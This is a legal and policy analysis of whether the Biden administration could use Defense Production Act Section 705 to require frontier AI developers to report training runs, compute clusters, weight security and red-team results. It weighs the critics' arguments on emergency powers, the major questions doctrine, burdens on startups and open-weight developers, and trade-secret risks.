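Many of the subjects BIS studied were military, such as ejection seats, explosives, parachutes and shipbuilding. Others were largely civilian, including footwear in 2017, telecommunications in 2012, the use of biotechnology in 2003 and the international market for encryption software in 1995. In 2020 BIS was studying the software in infrastructure networks.

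BIS had also studied AI itself, in a 1994 "critical technology assessment" that Bullock and colleagues describe as its last assessment of the sector before Biden's order. In March 2024, Chilson told Congress that the act had never been applied to AI, and Luke Nicastro told Congress that, to his knowledge, Commerce had never used its Title VII powers for that purpose. The 1994 assessment complicates both statements. The AI of that time had little in common with the models in Biden's order, but the government had already treated the technology as part of the industrial base.

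The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the surveys on the same legal authority it later cited for the AI reports. When it proposed regulations for the survey program in 2015, it cited Section 705 and a 2012 executive order that delegated the president's authority to Commerce. In a June 2025 notice, BIS again cited Section 705 and described the obligation to respond as "mandatory".

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security expected to survey about 28,000 companies a year, with each response taking an average of 11 hours, according to its *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*. By then Trump was back in office, and the bureau listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among its recent surveys, next to studies of flu vaccines, drug ingredients and older types of computer chip. The AI assessment was probably the January 2024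 survey.

The witnesses were therefore wrong about the history. Their mistake mattered because the AI requirement extended an established program of using the DPA to compel information, rather than creating a new use for the law. The administration presented it that way too. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the proposed rule would "build on BIS's long history" of surveys, according to the bureau.

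### How the AI reports differed from earlier surveys

The January 2024 survey, like earlier ones, was a questionnaire sent to companies that BIS had chosen. The proposed rule had less precedent, and the established survey program did not automatically justify it.

The most visible change was that the AI rule would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter for as long as they kept training large models. BIS had reviewed some industries repeatedly before, but as separate projects years apart. For example, it reviewed the makers of cartridge-actuated devices, which use small explosive charges for jobs such as firing ejection seats, in 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2013.

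Section 705 does not rule out frequent reports. It lets the president require "reports" and the "keeping of such records", "by regulation" as well as by subpoena. Together with the policy of continuous assessment, those words make frequency one of the critics' weaker legal points. AI was also changing much faster than the cartridge industry, so a study repeated every six years would have been little use.

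The rule would also have required any company planning a training run above the threshold to report to BIS without being asked, whereas in a normal survey BIS identifies companies and sends them a form. A company that willfully failed to report would have risked prosecution. Regulators often impose duties of this kind, which gives some support to Chilson's description of the requirement as regulatory. But the act does not require the government to identify each company before it can demand information.

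The contents of the reports are harder to defend. BIS's surveys typically ask for three years of past data and a one-year forecast, so there was precedent for asking AI companies about their plans. BIS says most of the data in these surveys is ordinary management information, which companies can gather quickly. But the AI reports would have taken each company about 30 times as long as an average survey, by BIS's estimates, and would have included the results of technical tests for dangerous abilities.

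Reliability tests fit the purpose of an industry study reasonably well, because the government cannot judge what an industry can supply without knowing whether its products work. Tests for help with biological weapons fit less well, and the case for including them depends on BIS's argument about countermeasures. The order also called for results on using software "to influence real or virtual events", a phrase so vague that it is hard to tell what the military would have learned from the results.

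The Bureau of Industry and Security also intended to use the AI reports differently from its usual surveys. It normally combines companies' answers into a report on the whole industry. Its page for the drug-ingredient survey tells companies that their individual responses will not affect their eligibility for government funding, and that it wants their forecasts only for "aggregate, statistical purposes". In the AI rule, it said the information would help the government determine which models were secure enough for defense products. No more than 15 companies would have reported, so each one's answers would have mattered individually.

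Raimondo had made the requirement sound even less like an industry study. On 26 January 2024, the day the first survey went out, she said companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety data "so we can review it", according to Bullock and colleagues. A company suing the government could have quoted her to argue that BIS was supervising the safety of AI products and had added the defense reasons later.

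That would not have been enough to win the case. Officials can have more than one reason for collecting information, and Section 705 does not forbid them to learn about safety while they study an industry. The government's position would have been strongest on computing clusters, training plans and security measures, because officials could use that information to judge who can build advanced models and whether an enemy could steal them.

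BIS's legal position would have been weakest on the proposed rule's open-ended questions, because Section 705 calls for officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins. BIS could have reduced the risk by publishing a fixed list of questions and explaining why the defense industry needed each answer.

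## Did the president need an emergency, or a vote of Congress?

Biden did not have to declare an emergency before demanding the reports, because Section 705 has no such condition. It is less clear whether he needed a new vote of Congress. Critics argued that decisions about regulating AI belonged to Congress, even if the act's wording was broad enough to cover the reports. The Supreme Court has used similar reasoning to strike down several federal policies, but no court ruled on the reporting requirement.

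### The emergency argument

Mike Rounds told Chatterjee and Bordelon that there was no national emergency on AI and that Congress had not created the Defense Production Act for this purpose. Nancy Mace was more concerned that the powers had "no logical sunset", because AI was here to stay.

Chilson (2024) extended this argument in his written testimony for Mace's March hearing, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. He said recent progress in AI continued a decades-long trend, and the United States was already ahead. The order did not say what the emergency was or when it would end, and he took its "ongoing" duties as a sign that the administration saw no end to the emergency. He added that most of the harms Biden listed, such as fraud, discrimination and job losses, were ordinary subjects for legislation.

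Chilson was right that Biden had not identified an emergency, but the act did not require him to. In Title I, Congress told agencies to write rules for priority orders "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions". The president can also use Title III without an emergency, although declaring one gives him more freedom. For example, he normally needs an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on purchases to fix a single industrial shortfall, but he can waive that requirement during a national emergency.

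Section 705 does not mention emergencies, so the president can use it in peacetime.

The order's rules on cloud providers' foreign customers did require an emergency, because they relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Under that law, the president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes mainly from abroad. Critics who said the domestic reports needed an emergency were applying a condition from that kind of law to the DPA.

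### Why critics called these emergency powers

The label came partly from the act's history. According to Mehra, Congress modeled the DPA on emergency powers from the Second World War. Many Americans knew the act from the pandemic, when Trump used it to order ventilators and masks.

Politico's report on the conservative campaign also referred to Biden's "emergency powers", as did Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat at Mace's hearing, defended the order by calling AI "urgent and imminent" rather than pointing out that the act did not require an emergency.

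Mace's complaint about the missing end date was also weaker than it sounded. The DPA itself was due to expire in September 2025, and without a renewal the Section 705 power would have ended with it. Emergencies under IEEPA can last much longer. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in a Supreme Court (2026) opinion on tariffs that dozens were still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier. If Biden had declared an AI emergency, his powers might have been harder to end.

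Critics had a better argument about how far the act had drifted from its original purpose. In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) called the act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties had used. But Congress had approved much of this expansion. According to Mehra, the 1950 definition of national defense covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

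### The claim that Congress must decide

Chilson told Mace's subcommittee that his most fundamental objection concerned Congress's constitutional power to make laws. He said the DPA did not let the president "skip ahead of Congress" while lawmakers were considering AI bills.

A bill has no legal force until it becomes law, so a president keeps his existing powers while Congress debates new ones. If Section 705 covered the reports, Biden was using a power that Congress had already given him. Chilson's constitutional objection therefore depended on his argument that the act did not cover them.

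Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute was more concerned about the long-term effects. In a written statement to the House Oversight Committee, she accepted that Congress might adopt a similar reporting requirement. But she warned that Congress finds it hard to take back authority once a president has claimed it, and that later presidents might use that authority for purposes Biden's supporters would dislike. She thought people who agreed with the policy should still worry about how Biden had made it.

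Huddleston's warning was reasonable, although it did not show that Biden had broken the law. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that Biden's use of the act made it harder for the company to argue that the law did not cover AI at all. Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which is much more coercive than the Section 705 power Biden used, so Biden's example would not have been enough to justify Hegseth's demand.

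### Could a president demand reports on any technology?

Mace asked the witnesses whether a president could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans from companies in any emerging field. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, Adam Thierer and Huddleston both said yes. Chilson saw no limiting principle in the order and expected others to follow Biden's example.

Opponents were largely right about how far Section 705 reaches, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had already used its survey program to study civilian technologies. A president could probably justify a similar study of quantum computers or drones, which have obvious military uses, but would have more trouble justifying one of dating apps.

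Nicol Turner Lee, the Democrats' witness, replied that the problem would disappear if Congress set some parameters. That did not answer Mace's question about the existing limits. Section 705 lets the government collect information but does not let it ban a product or require a license. A president who wanted to do either would need another law, however important the technology was.

This limit would not reassure a company that considered its training plans a trade secret, but it made the precedent narrower than the critics suggested.

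### The steel seizure case

The leading case on presidential power over industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He said a shutdown would endanger national defense. The companies sued, and two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no authority to take the mills.

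The DPA was already law and still included a power to requisition property. The government did not rely on that power and admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. Truman argued instead that the Constitution itself gave him enough authority.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such disputes. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. He called the middle ground a "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power and the outcome may depend on the circumstances.

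Biden was in the strongest legal position if Section 705 covered the AI reports, because Congress had then authorized them. Otherwise, he would have needed to rely on his own constitutional authority. A president has considerable independent authority over the armed forces and foreign affairs, but it is hard to see how that would let him demand test results from private companies at home.

Mehra cited *Youngstown* to show that courts do not simply accept a president's view of his own authority. He was right about that, but the case doesn't settle how a court would have ruled on Biden's order, because Truman seized steel mills without relying on a statute, while Biden cited one and asked for information. A judge following Justice Jackson's concurrence would have had to decide whether the wording of Section 705 authorized the order.

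### The major questions doctrine

The critics' best chance of winning in court was probably the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to have clear authorization from Congress before it can claim a power of vast economic or political significance. Vague wording that could be read to grant the power is not enough.

The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The Environmental Protection Agency had claimed it could set limits on power plant emissions by requiring a shift from coal to cleaner sources, under a law that told it to identify the "best system of emission reduction". The court held that this phrase did not clearly give the agency power to change how the whole country generated electricity.

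The justices used similar reasoning against a pandemic ban on evictions, a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers and Biden's cancellation of student debt. According to NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, Congress had given an agency broad authority in each case, but the court found the wording too unclear to justify that policy.

Mehra thought a court might apply the doctrine to Biden's AI order. She argued that companies would need to hire compliance staff and that reporting could delay their products, though she acknowledged that she had no dollar figure for the costs. She also argued that AI had great political significance, citing 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024.

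Judging by the available figures, the direct costs were probably small. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, which would come to $5 million even at $1,000 an hour. The eviction ban involved nearly $50 billion and the student debt plan $430 billion. If BIS had underestimated the work a hundredfold, the cost would still have been $500 million, about 1% of the amount at stake in the eviction case. Companies could also have continued training and releasing models while they prepared their answers, so reporting would not necessarily have delayed them.

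The political argument is harder to assess. AI was clearly an important subject, but a court would also have had to consider how much power the government was claiming over it. Requiring reports on a few very large models gives the government only minor power over AI. The state bills that Mehra counted covered AI in general, so they are little evidence of how important these reports are.

Courts also ask whether the government has used a law in the same way before. BIS could have pointed to its decades of mandatory surveys. Critics could have answered that none of those surveys required companies to keep reporting on the dangers of their products. The ruling might have depended on whether judges compared the AI reports with surveys in general or looked for an earlier case of mandatory safety reporting.

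The government's main advantage was the text of Section 705, which expressly lets the president require reports, the power Biden used, though it does not mention AI. In the power plant case, by contrast, the EPA had to rely on a phrase about reducing emissions as authority for a national energy transition.

### A duty to report and a duty to stop

Using Section 705 to stop companies from training or releasing models would have been harder for Biden to defend than requiring reports. The section doesn't mention licenses or bans, so its text would have given him much less support. He would also have been claiming much more power, since a rule that let officials block a commercial model could have cost a company billions of dollars.

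Bullock and colleagues, who supported AI regulation, wrote in their July 2024 memo that the DPA was a promising source of authority for some types of oversight, but that a robust system for tracking and licensing advanced models would "almost certainly require new legislation".

The order's unclear wording on red-teaming was the most doubtful part of the requirement. If BIS had read it as requiring particular tests, critics could have argued that the government was regulating how companies developed their products.

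### The tariff ruling

A later case helps show how the argument might have gone. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let Trump impose tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports, but its list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties.

Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine. He rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not apply to emergency laws, quoting Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". This suggests that declaring an emergency over AI would not have strengthened Biden's case under the doctrine.

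Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The three liberal justices reached the same result through ordinary interpretation of the law. The case therefore produced no majority for applying the doctrine to a president's own orders, a step that Mehra had described as possible but untested.

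Both sides can use the ruling. Roberts found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's half century, and critics could say the same about the DPA and AI safety reports. But all six justices in the majority thought it important that IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs, and Section 705 does contain the word "reports".

The government could also have argued that courts should defer more because the reports concerned national security. Mehra expected courts to do so if a president asked only about security weaknesses. Roberts accepted that Congress may intend to give presidents flexibility on national security, but he refused to presume this for tariffs, because they are a form of tax and the power to tax belongs to Congress. The Constitution does not similarly reserve the power to demand information.

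### Connolly's argument about an inactive Congress

Connolly agreed that Congress should lead in making policy. But he told Chilson that when one branch fails to act, it creates a vacuum that "almost demands the others act", depending on how urgent the problem is. He said an earlier Congress had passed about 100 laws in its first session but the current one only 31, half of which named post offices. In his view, Biden had done what Congress "ought to do but is not going to do".

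Jackson's opinion offers some support for this. He wrote that Congress's passivity may in practice enable or even invite a president to act alone. But he was describing the uncertain middle ground, where a president still needs some authority of his own. Congress does not transfer its powers to the president by failing to use them. Truman lost even though he, too, faced an urgent problem.

Mace disputed that there was a legislative vacuum. She said Congress was deliberately moving cautiously and had "wisely" chosen not to let the administration regulate AI differently from other technologies. But Congress neither forbids nor authorizes something by declining to pass a bill, so neither side could prove its legal case from the lack of AI legislation.

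Connolly also weakened the administration's position by presenting the order as a substitute for legislation. A safer argument would have been that Biden was carrying out a law Congress had already passed.

### Could Congress have set limits?

Turner Lee replied that Congress could settle the matter by legislating. Lawmakers could have narrowed Section 705, excluded AI from it or written a separate reporting law, though they would have had to override Biden's veto to take the power away from him.

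Congress had more leverage over the DPA than over a permanent law because it had to renew the act periodically. But waiting for the next renewal was a slow remedy for companies, since BIS sent its first survey 20 months before the act was due to expire.

The DPA requires congressional approval for some other actions. The president cannot use it to impose wage or price controls unless Congress passes a joint resolution, and he needs Congress's approval to ration gasoline among consumers. Congress placed no similar condition on requiring reports, which is good evidence that he did not need a separate vote each time he used Section 705, provided that the section covered the reports.

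Defenders could add that Congress had repeatedly renewed the DPA while BIS was using it for compulsory surveys. Those renewals suggest that lawmakers accepted the surveys, but not that they approved the AI requirement in Biden's order, which came later. Congress amended the act in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed the order, and left the Section 705 power in place. That is weak evidence of consent, because the changes were part of a very large annual defense bill.

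## Would the reports have burdened startups and open-source developers?

Very few startups could have afforded to train a model large enough to report in 2024, and no open-weight model released that year was large enough. For companies that reached the threshold, reporting would have cost little compared with training. The objection was stronger for biological models, which had a much lower threshold, and for later years, when cheaper computing would bring more companies over a fixed threshold.

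### How BIS estimated the burden

BIS expected zero to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and described them as "well-resourced technology companies". In the Federal Register, it reasoned that passing the thresholds required vast computing power, which small organizations typically lack. It also cited an April 2024 tally of large AI models by the researchers Rahman, Owen and You to support its view that virtually all models in use fell below the threshold. But it did not name the companies or explain why its upper estimate was 15.

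BIS gave even less support for its estimate of 5,000 hours a year. It did not show how it reached the figure or convert it into dollars. It said only that the extra hours did not require it to change the estimates for its whole survey program, which took companies about 300,000 hours a year by its 2025 figures.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce treated 333 hours a year as the most any company would need for reporting, but that figure was the average if all 15 companies reported. If only five had reported, the same total of 5,000 hours would have averaged 1,000 hours per company.

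The Chamber and SIIA may well have been right that the work would take longer than BIS estimated, but the burden would still have been modest for companies of this size. At ten times BIS's average estimate, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees to prepare its reports.

Federal law also requires agencies to analyze how a proposed rule would affect small organizations, unless they certify that it will not significantly affect many of them. The Commerce Department made that certification and skipped the analysis. It counted a business as small if its annual revenue was no more than $47 million. But a startup with almost no revenue would count as small and could still buy a great deal of computing power with investors' money.

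### What a reportable model cost to train

The cost of a training run is a better guide to who would have had to report than BIS's unexplained range. If a developer rented chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $139 million. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,000 chips running day and night.

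The speed and price are assumptions, but the result is roughly consistent with two outside figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimated from the model's benchmark scores that its training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $50 million at the example's speed and price.

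California's SB 1047, which Andreessen Horowitz opposed in August 2024, combined the same 10^26 threshold with a computing cost of at least $100 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS. Even if chips were twice as fast and half the price, the run in the example would cost about $35 million.

That covers only the final run. Companies also spend heavily on experiments to find the best training method before a long run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains. They must pay for staff and data as well.

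The example's $139 million is about three times the small-business standard's limit on annual revenue. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of estimates shows how close better-funded developers had come. The last column applies the example's rates, so it does not show what the companies actually paid.

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Share of threshold | Cost at example rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
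| Inflection-2 | Inflection | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10% | $14 million |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | $29 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | $53 million |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | $89 million |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | $640 million |

Inflection and Mistral were among the best-funded AI startups, and neither of their models reached a quarter of the threshold. Mistral's chief executive had signed the investors' letter to Biden, but the company is French, and BIS proposed to cover only organizations formed under American law.

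xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, was also a startup. Its Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations. The rule would therefore have covered at least one startup, but one that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

Reporting would have added little to such a budget. At $1,000 an hour, 333 hours of work would cost $333,000, or about 0.24% of the $139 million cost of the run. If BIS had underestimated the hours tenfold, the share would still have been below 2.5%.

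### Developers of open-weight models

The largest open-weight model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 38% of the threshold and came from Meta, one of the world's richest companies. Meta's planned Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI compiled its list. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for that model was 5.2 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold.

At Mace's March 2024 hearing, Adam Thierer warned that the order might hold back American developers while other countries advanced. He said that the United Arab Emirates had released an open-source model 2.5 times larger than America's largest, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. Four months later, while the order was in force, Meta released the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The order did not stop the most prominent American open-source developer, but one release cannot show that it had no effect on others.

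The threshold still looked high for open-weight models in 2026. *The Gap Closes Again* described DeepSeek's V4-Pro as the largest open-weight model anyone had released. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and the model uses 49 billion of its parameters to process each token. Multiplying those two figures together and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives an estimate of about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so BIS's rule would probably not have applied to it.

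Most startups that use open-weight models download an existing one rather than train their own from scratch. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Under BIS's proposal, downloading a model would not have triggered a report.

The requirements were less clear for fine-tuning. BIS defined training to include it but did not explain whether a developer should add its own computing operations to those used to train the original model. If the totals had to be combined, a startup making a small change to a very large model might have had to report. The order's interim threshold could have raised the same question.

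This problem was hypothetical in 2024, because nobody had released an open-weight model near the threshold. Even if the original training counted toward the total, a startup fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would have needed another 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold, which would have cost about $86 million. BIS should still have settled the question before it finished the rule. SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuned models, covering them only if the fine-tuning itself used more than a set amount of computing power and cost more than $10 million.

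### Reporting on weights that anyone can download

Developers also had to report who owned and possessed a model's weights and how they protected them. Unlike a company that keeps its weights secret, one that has published them cannot know everyone who has a copy or protect those copies.

The Center for Data Innovation said that open-source projects may have no clear owner and that many contributors lacked the means to track ownership and security measures. It feared that centralized reporting could discourage them from taking part. Mozilla (2024), which makes the open-source Firefox browser, asked BIS to clarify how the rule would apply to projects without a specific owner and suggested that the bureau develop a framework with groups such as the Open Source Initiative.

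BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include "any other organized group of persons", so an informal project could in theory have had to report. But the project would have needed about $139 million worth of computing, and whoever provided that much would probably have wanted a formal agreement about who controlled the model. Large open-weight models such as Llama came from companies with identifiable owners.

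A company like Meta could also have complied without much difficulty. The rule did not require anyone to keep weights secret, so the company could have described how it protected them before release and then said that it had published them. The more reasonable concern was that officials might treat publication as a security failure, and BIS could have addressed it by writing separate questions for open-weight models.

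### The lower threshold for biological models

The cost of training would have kept most startups below the general reporting threshold, but models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. At the rates in the example, a run of that size costs about $139,000, which many biotechnology startups and university laboratories could afford.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model required at least tens of billions of parameters, which would have excluded some startups and open-source developers. A university that trained a large enough model could still have counted as a "company" under BIS's proposed definition.

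BIS's estimates of how many companies would report, and how many hours it would take them, did not include these models, which it had left to a separate survey. SIIA, the Chamber and the Center for Data Innovation did not mention this gap in their comments, although the requirement was most likely to reach small developers through these models. BIS might have had good safety reasons for the low threshold, but it could not have defended it by saying that only wealthy technology companies would have to report.

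### Would the threshold have covered more companies over time?

A fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as chips improve. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the $139 million run would cost about $35 million after four years. BIS expected the number of covered organizations to grow, but said the commerce secretary would update the thresholds, which "may limit" the increase.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its forecasts for 2030 ranged from 61 models, if investment slowed, to 528 if it boomed. The institute concluded that 10^26 could become hard to use as a regulatory threshold within a few years.

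The known number of models above the threshold has risen more slowly. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That count is uncertain. Epoch's mid-2025 list had put GPT-4.5 below the threshold and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labeled the Claude estimate "speculative".

The real number was probably higher than three, because many developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to calculate their training compute. Epoch AI warns that its speculative estimates may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable estimates for recent models, and quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train Claude Mythos. BIS would have had a much better count if the reporting requirement had survived.

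Critics were right that the requirement would have covered more models over time. BIS found virtually none above the threshold in September 2024, and at least a few had passed it by 2026. But counting models overstates how many more companies would have had to report. A developer with five large models would still have sent one notification each quarter, and Epoch AI's forecast included models from other countries. The three models Epoch was tracking came from two companies, neither of them a small business.

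The longer-term risk to startups depended on whether officials raised the threshold. Mozilla suggested "a minimum update cycle of six months", which it said would keep the rule focused on the most advanced models. The order required the secretary to update the threshold regularly but did not specify a direction, so a future secretary could have lowered it. BIS had written the 10^26 threshold into the text of its proposed regulation, so it would normally have had to propose an amendment and invite comments before changing it, which would have given startups some warning.

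Biden could have protected small companies more directly by exempting them based on revenue. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, use the 10^26 threshold, but their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CSIS. A revenue test keeps startups exempt even when computing becomes cheap enough for them to reach the threshold. But it would also exempt a company with little revenue and billions of dollars from investors, so the government would get less information.

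### Staying below the threshold or moving abroad

Neil Chilson told Mace's subcommittee that some companies might keep their models small to avoid reporting. He thought this would damage American leadership in AI.

A company prepared to spend $139 million on a model would hardly have accepted a weaker one just to stay below the reporting threshold and save a few hundred hours of staff time. Chilson's warning is more plausible if companies feared handing over sensitive plans, or expected Congress to attach stricter rules to the same threshold later. Even then, a company that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations would have used only a tenth less computing power than the threshold of 10^26. It would have lost more by staying there while competitors moved far beyond the threshold.

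The only clear case of a company crossing the reporting threshold is modest evidence that the requirement did not deter large training runs. xAI released Grok-3 less than a month after Trump rescinded the order. At the chip speed in the example, a run of that size would take 100,000 chips more than four months, so xAI probably did most of the training while the requirement was in force. The evidence is only modest because xAI may have expected Trump to repeal the order, especially after he won the election in November 2024.

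William Timmons asked at the same hearing whether companies could avoid the requirement by developing their models overseas. Chilson said they "absolutely could" and that other countries were already recruiting AI startups with promises of lighter regulation. BIS's later proposal would have made this harder because it covered the foreign branches of American companies. To avoid reporting, a company would probably have had to set up a separate foreign business and train its models there, which would be a lot of trouble to avoid a disclosure rule. But a founder choosing where to start a company might have taken the rule into account.

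Mozilla raised a more practical problem for young companies by asking when a project counts as "planned". BIS wanted notice of any large training run planned within six months. A startup might intend to begin a run in five months if investors agreed to pay for it. The proposal did not make clear whether the startup would have to notify BIS before it had the money, and a willful failure to report could lead to prosecution. BIS could have fixed this by requiring notice only after a company had committed the funds or reserved the chips.

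### Did the requirement favor large companies?

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who had worked in healthcare technology for 20 years, compared the order to federal rules on electronic medical records. To keep receiving full Medicare payments, doctors had to use software that met those rules. Burlison said compliance costs had shut down many suppliers and left "basically a duopoly". Thierer agreed that this was bad for doctors and patients, and said Biden's order would add compliance costs.

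Compliance costs often favor large companies, which can spread them over more sales. But the medical-records rules applied to suppliers of all sizes, while Section 4.2 exempted developers below the threshold. Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine had already pointed out that such an exemption gives small competitors an advantage.

SIIA worried about "emerging start-ups" that wanted to use AI, including those working for national security agencies. Most such companies build products on models that others have trained, so they would have had nothing to report. Encode Justice, a youth organization that supported the rule, accepted that overly burdensome regulation could stifle innovation but argued that the government needed a clear view of what the largest developers were doing.

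The argument about incumbents is stronger for a company that has just grown large enough to report. Such a company would face the same questions as Google with fewer lawyers, a smaller safety team and less experience of dealing with BIS. Established companies might also have had more influence over the questions. The Chamber encouraged BIS to meet with organizations that might fall within the rule's scope, and SIIA wanted industry to help revise later surveys. A startup years from the threshold would probably not have been at those meetings.

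These disadvantages are real but small next to the cost of chips. A newcomer that could not afford 333 hours of reporting could not have afforded 69 million chip-hours either. The requirement may have slightly strengthened large companies' position, but the price of computing did far more to keep competitors out.

### Is computing power the right measure?

The Center for Data Innovation wanted BIS to choose models by performance because smaller models can be more dangerous than larger ones. It also said the thresholds should change as AI improved. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had recommended judging models by their capabilities in its July 2024 draft guidelines. The center acknowledged that the link between a model's capabilities and the harm it might cause can also be unclear.

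Later models gave this criticism some support. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Yet Transformer reported that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. One suspected reason was that other companies had developed more efficient training methods. When California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he similarly warned that smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

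This objection conflicts with the complaint that the requirement was too burdensome, because if small models can be dangerous, the government would need reports from more developers, including startups. BIS could also answer that it was using computing power only to decide who had to report, and would judge the risks from the test results. Computing power is a reasonable first filter because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks, as Epoch AI found.

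A performance threshold might have been harder on startups than one based on computing power. A developer can estimate the computing power for a planned run before it begins, but has to train and test the model to know how well it performs. BIS would have lost its advance notice of large runs, and small developers with promising models would have had to pay for tests to find out whether they needed to report.

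## Could the reports have exposed trade secrets or led to censorship?

BIS's proposed rule did not explain how the agency would store the reports, and a leak could have helped foreign hackers. But companies did not have to hand over their models, so nobody could have stolen a model from the government's files. The reporting requirement gave less reason to fear censorship. It focused on weapons, cyberattacks and security, though BIS kept the option of asking about other subjects.

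### The target-list argument

About three weeks after Biden signed the order, John Villasenor set out the security objection in Brookings' *How the White House’s AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023). He worried about two kinds of information.

The reports were to include the location and computing power of large clusters. Villasenor called this information a "target list" for a country planning a cyberattack to disable American computing infrastructure. He expected adversaries to try to steal it well before any attack. Nancy Mace repeated the phrase "target list" at her March 2024 hearing.

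The second was how companies protect their model weights. Villasenor compared the companies to a jewelry store that is safe partly because thieves have to guess what security it has. He thought a government database of these security measures could give hackers a "roadmap" to the computers that hold the models.

The second concern was more serious. A very large data center is hard to hide because it needs land, building permits and a great deal of electricity, so a foreign intelligence service could find many of them without BIS's help, though a list ranked by computing power would save it some work. A company's security arrangements are much harder to discover from outside. A thief would learn far more about them from a detailed report, such as a network plan with known weaknesses, than from a general statement like "We encrypt the weights and limit access."

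Villasenor doubted that the government could keep the reported information safe. He cited the theft of data on tens of millions of people from the Office of Personnel Management in the mid-2010s, and a breach in Maine that exposed the data of about 1.3 million people. He accepted that agencies such as the IRS must keep sensitive databases but saw "no inherent need" for a database of AI reports.

BIS later said in the Federal Register that the reports would help the government make sure that companies had adequate safeguards against the theft of their models. If officials had noticed weak security at a company and warned it, the reports could have made theft less likely, but officials could not have ordered improvements under Section 4.2.

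Villasenor advised the Commerce Department to assume that foreign states would steal whatever it collected, and therefore to accept "highly generalized" answers. Such answers would have protected companies but made it harder for BIS to judge whether a model was secure enough for military use.

BIS could have avoided this problem by collecting short summaries and reading the detailed security plans at each company's offices. Section 705 lets officials inspect records and premises, and a company can keep its documents where they are if it provides a certified copy or formally agrees with the government on what they contain.

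### What companies had to hand over

Mace said at the hearing that companies would have to share the "crown jewel secrets" of the most powerful AI systems, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. For most developers, the most valuable secrets are the model weights.

According to its text in the Federal Register, the order required companies to report who held the model weights and how the company protected them, but not to hand over the weights themselves, source code or training data. Mace asked the witnesses whether developers should have to hand over "all their test results and test data", but Section 4.2 mentioned only the results.

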